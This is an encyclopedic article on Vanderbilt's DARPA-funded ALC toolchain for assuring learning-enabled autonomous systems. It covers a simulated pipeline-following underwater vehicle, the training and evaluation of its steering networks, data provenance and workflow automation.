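# The Vanderbilt ALC toolchain and its underwater vehicle demonstrations

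## The DARPA program, the Vanderbilt project and the underwater mission

The Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC) toolchain is a set of software tools for building autonomous vehicles that rely on machine learning, and for arguing that those vehicles are safe. Researchers at Vanderbilt University built it from 2018 to 2022 with funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Engineers use it in a web browser to model the vehicle, run it in simulation, train neural networks on the data, check the networks and assemble the results into a safety argument. The team's main test case was an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) that follows and inspects a pipeline on the seafloor.

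Such a vehicle is a cyber-physical system, a machine whose software senses and controls physical processes. A learning-enabled component (LEC) is a part of that machine whose behaviour is learned from data, usually a neural network. On the pipeline vehicle, one LEC takes an image from the forward camera and returns the heading to steer. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* illustrates the appeal of LECs with road driving, where training a network on pictures of a road paired with a human driver's actions is easier than designing a complicated image-processing controller by hand.

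### Why learned components are hard to assure

Developers of safety-critical vehicles have traditionally followed a strict standard during design and then tested the finished system for compliance. DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy program in August of that year, and the program manager, Sandeep Neema, said that these standards had been developed around systems with a human in the loop. They are also based on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, compared two braking systems. In one, a driver brakes and electronics carry the command. The other brakes automatically to avoid a collision, using a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns the car's dynamics. Neema indicated on a slide that engineers could provide safety assurance for the manual system but not for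 the automated one.

Much of the trouble is that a training set is finite, which Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) call a fundamental problem in *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*. At sea the vehicle will meet situations that the training set lacks. The network may then return a wrong output, and the rest of the system may not detect the error. For example, the team's early training runs varied only the layout of the pipe, with a flat seabed, good visibility and a constant pipe size and colour. A network trained this way will still return a heading when silt covers half the pipe, in the same format and at the same rate as before.

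If *n* independent missions all end safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A thousand clean missions therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly three in a thousand, and even this bound holds only if later missions resemble the tested ones. For road vehicles, Neema's briefing cited estimates from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the testing needed would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation is cheaper, but DARPA judged that it offered very little confidence about rare, severe events.

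Controllers pose a further difficulty because their outputs affect their later inputs. In *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, a case study of the pipeline vehicle, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) warn that a learned controller may drive a system into states that the training data never represented. A small heading error carries the vehicle sideways, the next image shows the pipe from an unfamiliar angle, and the next heading may be worse. Good accuracy on stored images is therefore a poor guide to behaviour on a mission. For this reason, the researchers evaluated their networks inside the complete simulated vehicle, but they still considered test data alone generally insufficient for a safety-critical system. They also wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property.

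### What DARPA asked for

The program's central idea was continual assurance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance of safety and correct function that is provisional at design time, then monitored, updated and evaluated during operation as the system and its environment change. Before a pipeline mission, for example, engineers might argue that the vehicle will avoid rocks as long as the water is clear enough for its sensors. If the water turns cloudy an hour after launch, that condition fails. Confidence in the argument should then drop, and the vehicle should slow down or hand control to a simpler program.

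Neema's briefing split the work into four technical areas:

- Design for assurance covered modelling, formal verification and simulations that provoke unexpected behaviour.
- Assurance monitoring and control covered safer learning algorithms and run-time checks, including checks for a drift away from the training data.
- Dynamic assurance covered safety arguments that software can re-evaluate during operation.
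- Integration and experimentation supplied the vehicles and the challenge problems.

DARPA barred winners of an integration contract from the other three areas, so the developers of the assurance methods had to demonstrate them on another team's platform.

Much of the design depended on what Neema called conditional evidence. A proof or test result about a learned component is valid only while certain assumptions hold, so the people who produce the evidence have to tell the people who build the monitors which assumptions to check. The briefing also gave numerical targets, but Neema marked them as illustrations and told bidders to propose metrics suited to their own methods.

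| Quantity | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that verification can handle | 10 or more dimensions, no LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs |
| Computing overhead of run-time monitoring | none given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the safety argument | none given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
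| Physical trials needed for assurance | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

A dimension here is one of the quantities that describe the system's state, such as depth, speed or heading. The target was a thousandfold cut in physical trials, which would leave between 10 and 100 of them. Proofs, simulations and monitors would have to replace the rest.

The phases were to last 18, 15 and 15 months. DARPA wanted the program to produce publicly available tools that engineers could build into their own design software, for both commercial and military use. By the end of the first phase, the program had demonstration platforms in the air, on land and under water. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the underwater group consisted of Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, working with the defence company Northrop Grumman.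 The work Neema listed for the second phase included scaling up, covering more hazard scenarios and making the systems more robust to changes in the environment.

### The Vanderbilt project

Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists Gabor Karsai as principal investigator, with Xenofon Koutsoukos, Taylor Johnson, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey as co-investigators. The project's separate website also lists Theodore Bapty. The university gives the funding as $7.4 million and the dates as April 2018 to April 2022.

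The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, handled the contract, number FA8750-18-C-0089. The award notice in AFCEA's *Air Force Research Laboratory Examining Autonomous Cyber Systems* gives an initial value of $7,196,463, an end date of April 26, 2022, and 34 offers received. HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*, an entry in a commercial contracts database, shows a later extension to August 30, 2024 and a total of $9,917,853. The university's figure is between the two and may reflect an early amendment.

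Karsai, in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, divides the work into three lines: verification, assurance and the toolchain.

Verification, which Johnson's group led, depends on the notion of a reachable set. For a network *F* and a set of inputs *X*, the output reachable set is

*Y* = { *F*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *X* },

that is, every output the network can produce from any input in *X*. Suppose a network receives the distance to a rock and returns a change of heading. A test at 20 metres yields one answer. The reachable set for all distances from 20 to 21 metres contains every answer in that range, including those for the infinitely many distances that nobody tried. The same idea applies to the whole vehicle, where the reachable set holds every position it could occupy at a given moment from a given set of starting states.

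Exact sets can take a lot of computation, so the software often computes an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains the true one. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe region, no possible path enters that region. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may lie entirely outside the exact set. Johnson's group represented the sets mainly as star sets, a compact geometric form.

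The assurance line produced assurance monitors and assurance cases. An assurance monitor is run-time software that scores how much an LEC's current input or output can be trusted. It is meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from conditions that the training data did not represent, such as cloudy water after training in clear water. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pipeline vehicle, the top claim might be that it never hits the pipe. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the network returns safe headings, and test results and proofs would support those. The team drew its cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language for such arguments.

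The toolchain work combined these techniques with the modelling, training and testing tools in one environment. Vanderbilt University also set measures of success. Verification had to handle networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, within an acceptable time, such as 60 minutes at design time. The monitors had to miss few real problems and raise few false alarms. The toolchain had to offer new functions to developers of autonomy software and be usable by skilled engineers.

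### The mission, the simulators and the two vehicles

DARPA's underwater challenge was to assure a vehicle that inspects seafloor infrastructure along a set path, without prior exposure to a map of the area. Neema noted that underwater missions take longer and that navigation, sensing and communication work less well there. Fuel savings are still a commercial reason to use such vehicles. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, report that a conventional host vessel may burn 10,000 to 15,000 litres of fuel a day, and that a small unmanned craft uses up to 95 percent less.

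In the Vanderbilt version of the mission, the vehicle must follow a pipeline, keep it in view and avoid obstacles. The main hazard in the 2019 experiments was the pipeline itself. The vehicle had to avoid striking it, keep it in the camera's view and maintain a minimum speed. Later work added other obstacles. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), which reuses the team's safety argument as test material, gives plants and rocks as examples.

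The team developed the mission on three layers of software. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is, despite its name, a messaging layer that lets a camera program publish images and a planning program subscribe to them. Gazebo simulates robots and their surroundings, and UUV Simulator extends it with underwater vehicles and environments. Manhães (2018), the lead developer of UUV Simulator, considered simulation before deployment crucial because collision avoidance under water remained difficult and some missions were hard to repeat in real life. The simulator's fidelity is limited. Its developers describe it as a research prototype that is not ready for production use, and they tell users to check it against their own requirements before any safety-relevant application.

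The work used two simulated vehicles. One, the ECA A9, is supplied by the UUV Simulator project as an add-on package and belongs to a class of vehicles for long, mostly autonomous missions. One propeller pushes it forward and four fins steer it. The 2019 pipeline experiments used its forward-looking camera and its speed and position sensors.

The BlueROV2 is a smaller machine that normally works on a tether under a human pilot. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021) describes how the Vanderbilt team turned it into an autonomous vehicle in simulation. Four of the vehicle's six thrusters sit at 45 degrees in the horizontal plane, and the other two act vertically to control depth and roll. A pilot can move it sideways, but the simulator's controller treats it as a vehicle that travels forward and turns. In this version, side-scan sonar maps the pipeline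 and forward-looking sonar finds obstacles. The four horizontal thrusters can produce the same motion in more than one way. The finned vehicle has a single propeller and lacks this redundancy, so the methods for handling a failed actuator differ between the two.

### The links that end-to-end assurance needs

End-to-end assurance would let an engineer trace a claim about a real vehicle back to the requirement behind it, with no missing steps. The steps run from the requirement through a system model, data, a trained network, verification, a run-time monitor and an assurance case to the vehicle itself. The example of a rock beside the pipeline can illustrate what each step does.

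"Avoid the rock" is too vague to check. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write the requirement as a condition on every time *t* between the start and the end of a run:

‖*X*ᵥ(*t*) − *X*ₒ(*t*)‖₂ > δ.

Here *X*ᵥ is the vehicle's position, *X*ₒ the obstacle's, and δ the smallest allowed distance, which they set at two metres from the obstacle's centre. The network outputs commands rather than positions, so the system model has to represent how sonar readings reach the network, how a controller converts the commands into thrust and how the vehicle then moves.

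Engineers need a record of the training data because it determines which rocks, approach angles and water conditions the network has learned from. They also need to know which data produced each network. This recorded history is called provenance. If someone retrains the network, any earlier proof applies only to the old version.

Verification then covers a stated set of starting conditions, using equations for the vehicle's motion. If the equations are wrong, the proof does not apply to the real vehicle. A run-time monitor has to check that the mission stays within the conditions that the evidence covers, and its alarm has to trigger an action. Hartsell and colleagues propose a separate safety controller that can take over, for example by slowing the vehicle. They require it to be designed and verified independently of the LEC.

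The assurance case links these pieces to the original requirement and shows which claims still lack support. It must also justify the move from simulation to real water, where the sonar is noisier, currents push the hull and thrusters wear. Neema's briefing gives an example schedule for a surface ship, with simulation in the first two phases and a physical stand-in for the ship only in the third.

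## From a system model to a network that follows a pipeline

In October 2019, Hartsell and colleagues published their case study of the finned pipeline vehicle. It covers the work from a block diagram to a neural network that steers the vehicle along a simulated pipe, and it extends their April 2019 account of the same vehicle. The network chose only the heading, while conventional software handled depth, speed and the fins.

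### Modelling the vehicle

Programs that run on ROS exchange messages over named channels called topics, so an engineer who uses the toolchain begins with a library of message types. Each entry lists the fields of one type, much like a structure in C. An image message, for example, has fields for height, width and pixel values. The message library for the pipeline vehicle had 27 elements.

The component library's 21 elements describe the parts that send and receive these messages. A component block lists its input and output ports, each with a message type and a topic. The camera block has an output port for images, and the path planner has an input port of the same type. A block can also hold parameters, a file for starting the component, and smaller blocks, so an engineer can treat the whole controller as one component or open it and work on the parts.

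Engineers then place instances of these blocks in a system diagram and connect their ports. The notation comes from SysML (Systems Modeling Language), a standard set of diagrams for describing machines and their software. Hartsell and colleagues support only some of SysML's block diagrams, but they let one block hold several alternative implementations. Connections can carry signals, power or material. Signals travel in one direction, such as an image from the camera to the planner, while power connections have no direction because the connected parts affect each other, as a motor and propeller do. Every instance stays linked to its library block, so correcting the block corrects every diagram that contains it.

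In the diagram of the vehicle's controller, a path planner takes camera images and odometry (the vehicle's measurements of its own motion) and returns a desired heading. A PID controller, a standard feedback controller, compares this with the current heading and calculates a correction. In its textbook form the correction is

*u*(*t*) = *K*₁ *e*(*t*) + *K*₂ ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*(*t*)/d*t*,

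where *e* is the difference between the desired and the actual heading. The three constants set how strongly the controller responds to the present error, to its accumulated total and to its rate of change. Two further components translate the result into commands for the propeller and the four fins.

Depth and speed had fixed setpoints. In the April design, the planner returned a three-dimensional direction, but the PID controller discarded the part that would have pitched the vehicle up or down, so any planner could steer only left or right.

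The path planner block contains three interchangeable implementations:

- A conventional algorithm reads the pipe's true position from the simulator. No such reading exists at sea, so this planner works only in simulation.
- A neural network works from camera images alone, in simulation or on a real vehicle.
- A waypoint follower steers through a fixed list of points, which means that somebody has to know the route in advance.

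An assembly model is the system diagram with one implementation selected for every component. Only the planner had more than one implementation. It had three, so the vehicle had three valid assemblies. With two interchangeable cameras, there would have been six. An engineer can record data with the conventional planner, swap in the network, and test it on an otherwise identical vehicle.

The toolchain generates ROS launch files from these models. A launch file lists the programs to start and their settings, so one command starts the whole simulated vehicle in the chosen assembly. In 2019 engineers had to supply the planner's algorithm, the PID arithmetic and the fin mapping as ordinary code, because the toolchain did not generate the programs themselves. A diagram could therefore be correct while the code behind it was wrong. For example, if the planner returned radians and the PID controller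 expected degrees, the diagram would not show the mismatch when both ports used the same numeric message type.

A later version narrowed this gap a little. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of project slides by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes a generator that also writes skeleton source code for each component and the routine code that connects it to a neural network. Engineers must still write the custom code that determines what each component does, but the generator preserves that code when they change the diagram and regenerate the skeleton.

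### Twenty-four training runs

To run the vehicle, an engineer builds an experiment model, which combines one assembly with settings for the environment, the mission and the execution. Environment settings include the terrain and the weather. Mission settings specify the objective, here to follow a pipe, and whether the path planner, a person with a joystick or a list of waypoints guides the vehicle. Execution settings include time limits, start-up delays and where to store the data. An optional block of Python code runs after the experiment to calculate scores and draw plots.

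For the training data, Hartsell and colleagues selected the conventional planner, let it steer, and placed the pipe on a flat, empty seabed. They then added a campaign, which repeats one experiment over all combinations of the listed parameter values. Each pipe had two straight sections with a bend between them, and the six shapes differed in the angle of the bend. Every shape also appeared in mirror image, so that the data contained as many left turns as right turns. The vehicle followed each of these twelve pipes once as closely as it could and once with random noise added to its path:

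6 shapes × 2 orientations × 2 noise settings = 24 runs.

A planner with perfect information keeps the vehicle on course, so its clean runs contain few pictures of the pipe from off-course positions. A network trained only on those pictures has few examples of how to get back. The noisy runs add such examples because, when noise pushes the vehicle to one side, the camera records the view from there and the planner supplies the heading that leads back to the pipe.

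Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA dealt with the same problem on roads in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). They trained a network called DAVE-2 to steer a car from camera images. Because a human driver mostly stays in the lane, they mounted two extra cameras to the left and right of the centre one and warped the images to imitate other positions and angles. They gave each altered image a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The warping treats everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorts cars, trees and buildings. Gazebo can render the view from any position without that distortion. In both cases the engineers chose how far off course the examples go, and a vehicle that drifts further again meets views it was not trained on.

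Campaigns suit small grids, because the number of runs multiplies with each new property. McClellan, a student who worked on the toolchain's data collection, gives the example of two bend angles, each with and without a water current, which makes four runs. Adding three levels of water clarity, three currents and three seabeds to the 24 runs would make 648. McClellan's report on that work, *Model-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, describes linking the Gazebo simulator to Scenic, a language in which an engineer describes a scene by probability distributions. The engineer gives a range for the bend angle and another for the current, and the software draws as many scenes as the budget allows. However, a particular combination, such as a sharp bend in a strong current, may never come up.

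### Learning to imitate the planner

The 24 runs yield pairs of an image *x*ᵢ and a heading *y*ᵢ, where the heading comes from the conventional planner. Training adjusts the network *F* so that its own headings come close to the planner's. The usual measure of the gap, and the one that Hartsell and colleagues report, is the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)².

This is supervised learning by imitation. The planner computes the heading from the pipe's true coordinates, and the network has to recover the same heading from pixels. The planner produces a label for every image, so labeling takes no extra work. The planner's heading also defines the correct answer, so if the planner cuts corners on sharp bends, a network that imitates it perfectly will do the same. The toolchain also supported reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards while it acts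 in the simulator, but the 2019 vehicle did not use it.

In the toolchain, a training model points to a network design, a set of recorded runs and the training settings. The engineer can test another design by replacing the network definition and running the training model again. The team wrote 33 lines of Python to extract the right data from the recordings and shrink the camera's 768 × 492 images to the size each network expects.

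The team compared three existing convolutional networks. Such networks slide small filters across an image to pick out features, then pass the result to fully connected layers, where every input has its own weight for every output. Rausch-Net, which Rausch and colleagues designed to steer a simulated car, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. CaffeNet, a variant of the image classifier AlexNet, has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. The team changed the last layer of each network so that it returned a single number.

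They set aside a random 20 percent of the data for testing and trained on the rest. In a new experiment, each network then steered the vehicle along a pipe that was not in the training data. The pipe bent 60° to the left and, a short distance later, 30° to the right. They measured heading error as the root mean square, over the run, of the difference between the network's heading and the one the conventional planner would have given.

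| Network | Saved size (MB) | Test loss (MSE) | Heading error on the new pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 3.0 | 0.0018 | 0.439° |
| Rausch-Net | 308.3 | 0.0020 | 0.590° |
| CaffeNet | 535.1 | 0.0453 | 3.643° |

DAVE-2 did best on both measures and was about a hundredth of the size of Rausch-Net, despite having twice as many layers. It is probably smaller because it shrinks the picture to very little before the fully connected layers. The filters in its first three layers move two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the picture's height and width. A network that passes a large picture to a fully connected layer needs millions of weights there, while Bojarski and colleagues put DAVE-2 at about 250,000 weights in total. Size matters on a small submersible with limited power and computing capacity, although the comparison did not include the time each network takes to process an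 image.

DAVE-2 looks like a sound choice, even though the accuracy gap between it and Rausch-Net is only 0.15° on one run and could be chance. If the two were equally accurate, an engineer would still choose DAVE-2 for its 3 MB size. It is harder to judge how well DAVE-2 follows pipes, which the two accuracy columns measure only in part.

### Neighbouring frames and the test loss

The test set came from the same 24 runs as the training data, although a test set is supposed to contain data unlike what the network trained on. Hartsell and colleagues describe it as a set of data points, which suggests that they drew individual frames at random. Consecutive video frames are almost identical, since at ten frames a second and a speed of one metre a second the vehicle moves only ten centimetres between them. Bojarski and colleagues sampled their road video at ten frames a second because a higher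 rate would have added images too similar to be useful.

With a random 80/20 split, 96 percent of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both neighbours are in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The neighbouring frames have nearly the same image and heading, so a network could score well on these test frames by memorising the training frames. The test loss therefore measures how well the network fills in gaps within runs it has trained on, which is easier than following a new pipe.

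*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect of such a split on a different task, separating an image into the colour of its surfaces and the light that falls on them. A random split of frames gave a score of 17.65 decibels for surface colour, where higher is better. Training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part gave 17.28, and testing on entirely new scenes gave 16.16. The drop of 1.49 decibels between the random split and new scenes corresponds to a squared error about 40 percent larger. The split by time also overstated the network's performance on new scenes, because characters, materials and lighting carried over from training to testing. The size of the effect will differ for steering, but the cause is the same.

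The usual remedy is to split by whole recording. *Underwater Dead Reckoning with Deployable Situation-Triggered Covariance Scheduling* (2026), a study of how an underwater vehicle can estimate its position from its own sensors, divides 14 recordings into eight for training, two for validation and four for testing, so that no frame leaks from one group to another. The Vanderbilt team could have done the same with its 24 recordings, but a random split would still have leaked pipeline data between groups, because each pipe appears once without noise and once with it. A stricter test would hold out all four runs of one shape and train on the other 20 recordings. Repeating this for each of the six shapes would have given six results on unfamiliar bends.

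It is unclear whether the random split made the test loss look better than it should, because the loss has no stated unit. The square root of DAVE-2's loss is about 0.042. If the unit is degrees, the error on the new pipe was ten times larger than on the test frames, as one would expect if the split made the loss look too good. If it is radians, 0.042 is about 2.4°, and the error on the new pipe was less than a fifth of the error on the test frames. That is also possible, since half the training runs had noise and therefore contained harder views.

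The ranking of the three networks is more reliable, because they shared the same split and ranked in the same order on the new pipe. Leakage should also favour the networks with the most weights, since they can memorise the most, yet the largest network ranked last.

CaffeNet's result is also odd because a shortage of data would not normally produce it. Hartsell and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data for the two larger networks, and that CaffeNet did poorly because it was designed for classification. A network trained on too little data typically memorises it, then fails on new cases. Because the test set contained near-copies of the training frames, such a network should have a low test loss and a high error on the new pipe. CaffeNet's test loss was 25 times DAVE-2's. It apparently failed to fit even familiar frames, which points to a problem in training, such as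 an unsuitable learning rate, more than to a shortage of data. Rausch-Net, at more than half CaffeNet's size, did not have this problem. Comparing CaffeNet's loss on its own training frames with its test loss would show which explanation is right.

### One new pipe, on a flat seabed in clear water

The run on the new pipe is better evidence, since none of its frames could have been in the training set. Every training pipe had one bend, but the new pipe also had a second bend soon after the first, so the vehicle had to turn right when it had barely finished turning left. The pipe was otherwise similar to the training pipes, and the six training angles, which the case study does not list, may well have included bends as sharp as 60°.

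There was only one such pipe, and the table gives one figure per network. Without tests on several pipes, or several trainings of the same network from different random starting weights, we can't tell how much of the difference between 0.439° and 0.590° is due to chance. The selection process may also have affected the scores. In the April account, Hartsell and colleagues repeatedly trained and evaluated networks, adjusting settings such as the number of passes through the data, before they selected a modified DAVE-2. If they used the test pipe to choose the network, its score on that pipe will be slightly too good. This effect is small with three candidates but grows with each round of tuning.

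A larger gap is that the April training runs took place in clear water. *Optical Ocean Recipes* (2025) trained a network to outline objects in underwater images of one water type at a time. After training on the type labelled 3C, the network scored 0.80 out of 1 on new images of that type and 0.43 on each of two others. The image sets were tiny, with 46 training images per type and about ten for validation, and outlining objects differs from choosing a heading. Still, there is no more reason to expect a steering network trained only in clear water to cope with murky water, and the 2019 evaluation did not test this.

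Within a year the team had changed the design. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020) describes a vehicle with two networks. One labels each pixel of a sonar image as pipe, seafloor or obstacle, and the other turns that information into control commands. Sonar depends much less on clear water than a camera does. The training scenarios varied the layout of the pipe, started the vehicle from random positions and put random obstacles in its path. A later release, documented on the ALC Toolchain's *Challenge Problems* page, also tracks the pipe with sonar and a perception network. The heading errors in the table apply only to the earlier camera design.

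### Heading error and the risk of collision

The team built its safety case on the claim that the vehicle will never hit the pipe, but heading error is weak evidence for that claim. It compares the network's heading with the conventional planner's at the same moment and does not measure the vehicle's distance from the pipe. A vehicle that has drifted three metres to one side can have a heading error of zero if the network and the planner give the same heading for its return.

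An average can also hide a short failure. DAVE-2's 0.439° could come from a steady error of that size, or from perfect agreement for 99 percent of the run and an error of 4.39° for the other 1 percent, since the square root of 0.01 × 4.39² is 0.439. If that 1 percent falls in the bend, the vehicle is off course where steering matters most.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. Over 100 metres, a constant bias of 0.439° would carry the vehicle about 0.8 metres sideways, and one of 3.643° about 6.4 metres. In practice the camera limits this drift, because the network can steer back when the pipe moves to one side of the picture. Errors that alternate between left and right mostly cancel. DAVE-2's plot suggests errors of this kind, since the predicted heading was noisy but otherwise close to the ideal heading. However, the part of the PID controller that responds to rate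 of change can pass this jitter on to the fins.

The vehicle's height above the pipe on the seabed depends on the depth controller, which the network does not influence. On a flat seabed, a vehicle that holds its depth stays the same vertical distance from the pipe whatever its heading. If the seabed rises one metre in every fifty, the vehicle loses two metres of clearance over 100 metres, even with a perfect heading. The training and evaluation runs did not test a sloping seabed. Heading error matters more for keeping the pipe in view, because a wrong turn moves the pipe towards the edge of the image, and the network cannot follow the pipe once it leaves the image.

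In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, a study of road vehicles, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that a network's prediction error on stored data does not necessarily track how well it drives, and that two networks with the same error can drive very differently. Choosing better validation data and a better error measure improved the match considerably. Hartsell and colleagues avoided part of the problem by letting each network steer, so its mistakes affected what the camera recorded next. But the score they tabulated is still a prediction error, which is a further reason to treat it with caution.

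Bojarski and colleagues scored the driving itself. They ran DAVE-2 in a simulator on recorded routes that covered about 100 miles, and whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, they counted an intervention and reset it. They assumed that each intervention would cost a real driver six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − 6 × interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100.

Ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90 percent. A pipeline version of this metric could count how often the vehicle came too close to the pipe or lost sight of it. The data for this existed, since in April the team had already measured how well the vehicle kept the desired separation from the pipe and whether the pipe stayed in view. Karsai and colleagues also list distance from the ideal path and pipe visibility among the toolchain's evaluation metrics. The October comparison of the three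 networks reports neither. Even with those measures, one run per network would show little about collisions, because a single run without contact is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision rate of up to 95 percent.

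## Recording data and automating the development steps

The heading errors of the three steering networks are useful evidence only if an engineer can trace each network to its training run and the simulated missions that supplied its data. The team trained and evaluated networks repeatedly before settling on DAVE-2, so files from several versions accumulated. In the October 2019 case study, Hartsell and colleagues call manual record-keeping slow and prone to error, and they built the toolchain to keep these records automatically.

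### Two stores and a hash that joins them

The system diagrams, experiment settings and training set-ups are all models in WebGME, the web-based modelling environment on which the team built the toolchain. Several people can edit the same diagram at once. WebGME keeps a history of the models much as Git does for source code. For each update it stores only the changes and labels the new state with a hash, so an engineer can return a model to any earlier point. Every edit becomes a very small commit, according to WebGME's documentation, and other programs can work from one fixed commit while people carry on editing. An overnight campaign can therefore keep its original settings even if a colleague changes the pipe's bend angle while it runs.

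Recordings from the simulator are too large for this database. One uncompressed colour image from the vehicle's camera takes up about 1.1 MB, so ten minutes of video at ten frames a second would take up 6.8 GB. Simulations and training jobs run on separate execution servers, often with graphics processors, which upload their output to a file server. WebGME stores only a uniform resource identifier (URI) containing the data's location and SHA-1 hash.

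SHA-1 computes a 160-bit number, called a hash, from the contents of a file. If one bit of the file changes, the hash almost certainly changes. Software that fetches a recording can compute the hash again and compare it with the one in the URI. If the two match, the recording is the one the simulation produced.

The hash reveals whether the stored data have changed, although Hartsell and colleagues say it ensures that the data stay identical. It can't restore a deleted or damaged file, so the file server also needs backups. SHA-1 is also weak against deliberate forgery. In 2017, researchers at CWI in Amsterdam and at Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. It still detects disk errors and accidental overwriting, which are more likely problems in a research project.

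### Tracing a network back to its simulated runs

Each time someone executes a model, the toolchain writes a metadata file and stores it with the results. The file contains the parameters and configuration needed to repeat the run, plus references to the run's inputs. For a training run, these are the URIs of all data files in the training set. If training continued from an earlier network, the file also contains a copy of that network's metadata. For an evaluation, the file refers to the trained networks used.

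An engineer with access to the metadata files could trace DAVE-2's 0.439° back to the network's training data. The metadata for the evaluation run on the new pipe refers to the trained network, whose own metadata lists the recordings from the 24 training runs. Each recording's metadata gives the settings of that run: the assembly with the conventional planner, the pipe's shape and orientation, and whether the campaign added noise to the path. The engineer could also look up the six bend angles and check whether the network had trained on a bend as sharp as 60°.

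The copy of the earlier network's metadata matters when training happens in stages. If the team had trained DAVE-2 on the 12 clean runs and later continued with the 12 noisy ones, the second training run would list only the noisy recordings as its data, and the copied metadata would identify the clean ones. The toolchain's dataset manager lets engineers browse and analyse this lineage, and Vanderbilt University describes a DataSets section of the interface that gives access to the stored data.

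According to Karsai's 2022 slides, the records had expanded to cover validation and evaluation data as well as training data, and they linked each data set to any network that had helped generate it. These links matter when a learned component steers the vehicle during data collection, because the network's mistakes then affect the data for the next network.

### What the record guarantees

An engineer can use the record to check that a file is the one a past run used, and to trace each result back through its inputs to the original simulations.

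The stored settings let an engineer launch the same run again, but the second run may not match the first exactly. The 80/20 split of the frames was random, so anyone who repeats the training needs the same random seed to get the same split. Programs on the Robot Operating System also exchange messages asynchronously, and small differences in timing can put the simulated vehicle in a slightly different place. The versions of the simulator and the hand-written code can also affect the result. Assured Autonomy's *ALC Toolchain*, a page on the program's tool portal, describes a later release with a Git server for the components' source code and a registry of Docker images, which package programs with the libraries they need so that the same software can run again on another machine.

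None of this shows that the data are representative or that the labels are right. The April training runs covered only flat seabeds and clear water, however completely they were recorded. The hash check also can't detect wrong labels. If a bug in the conventional planner had shifted every heading by two degrees, all 24 recordings would still pass, and repeating the training would reproduce the bias.

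Once someone found the bug, an engineer could use the lineage to list every network trained on the faulty recordings, then retrain those networks and withdraw any test results that depended on them. Without the records, the team would have to guess which networks the bug had affected.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) points out that lineage does not ensure that test data are independent of training data either. In the DAVE-2 case, the training and test frames came from the same 24 recordings. The metadata show this overlap, but a person still has to recognise that it weakens the test.

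The history can also be incomplete at its start, because the toolchain accepts outside data through an upload utility. For a sonar survey from a real vehicle, the automatic record would begin at the upload, and someone would have to record the location, sensor and water conditions separately.

### A language for chaining the steps

In 2019 the toolchain could run any single activity automatically, such as a simulation or a training job, but a person still had to notice when a simulation finished, point the training model at the new data, start the training and set up the evaluation afterward. If a job ended overnight, the server stood idle until somebody arrived. Engineers could write scripts to connect the steps, but Hartsell and colleagues argued in their 2020 paper on workflow automation that such scripts break easily and are hard to reuse. They also have no link to the system models,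 so someone has to update the references by hand every time a model changes.

Their alternative was a graphical workflow language inside the toolchain. Its basic unit is the job, which represents one step of the process. A job links to one or more existing activity models, which carry out that step. An initializer sets up an activity before it starts, for example by specifying which data set a training model should use. Input ports bring in results from earlier jobs, and output ports pass results on.

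Data edges connect an output port to an input port. If a data edge runs from "collect data" to "train network", the training job receives the recordings and cannot start before they exist. To create a loop, the engineer adds an iteration block that contains a Python script. After a pass, the script examines the results, determines whether another pass is needed, and updates the activity models for the next pass. A "check" edge marks where the script runs, and a "repeat" edge marks the job where the next pass begins. The script can read everything that earlier jobs produced and keep selected values from one pass to the next.

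The 2020 executor, the program that runs these workflows, used Gradle, a tool normally used to compile and package software. The executor translated the diagram into a text file. Gradle read the file and built a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks linked by dependencies that never form a loop. Each task ran when the tasks it depended on had finished.

A loop breaks this rule. If training depends on data collection and data collection depends on the evaluation of the trained network, each task waits for another and none can start. Hartsell and colleagues solved this with a separate process that runs Gradle once per pass. On the second pass, data collection depends on the completed evaluation from the first pass, so the graph for each pass contains no cycle.

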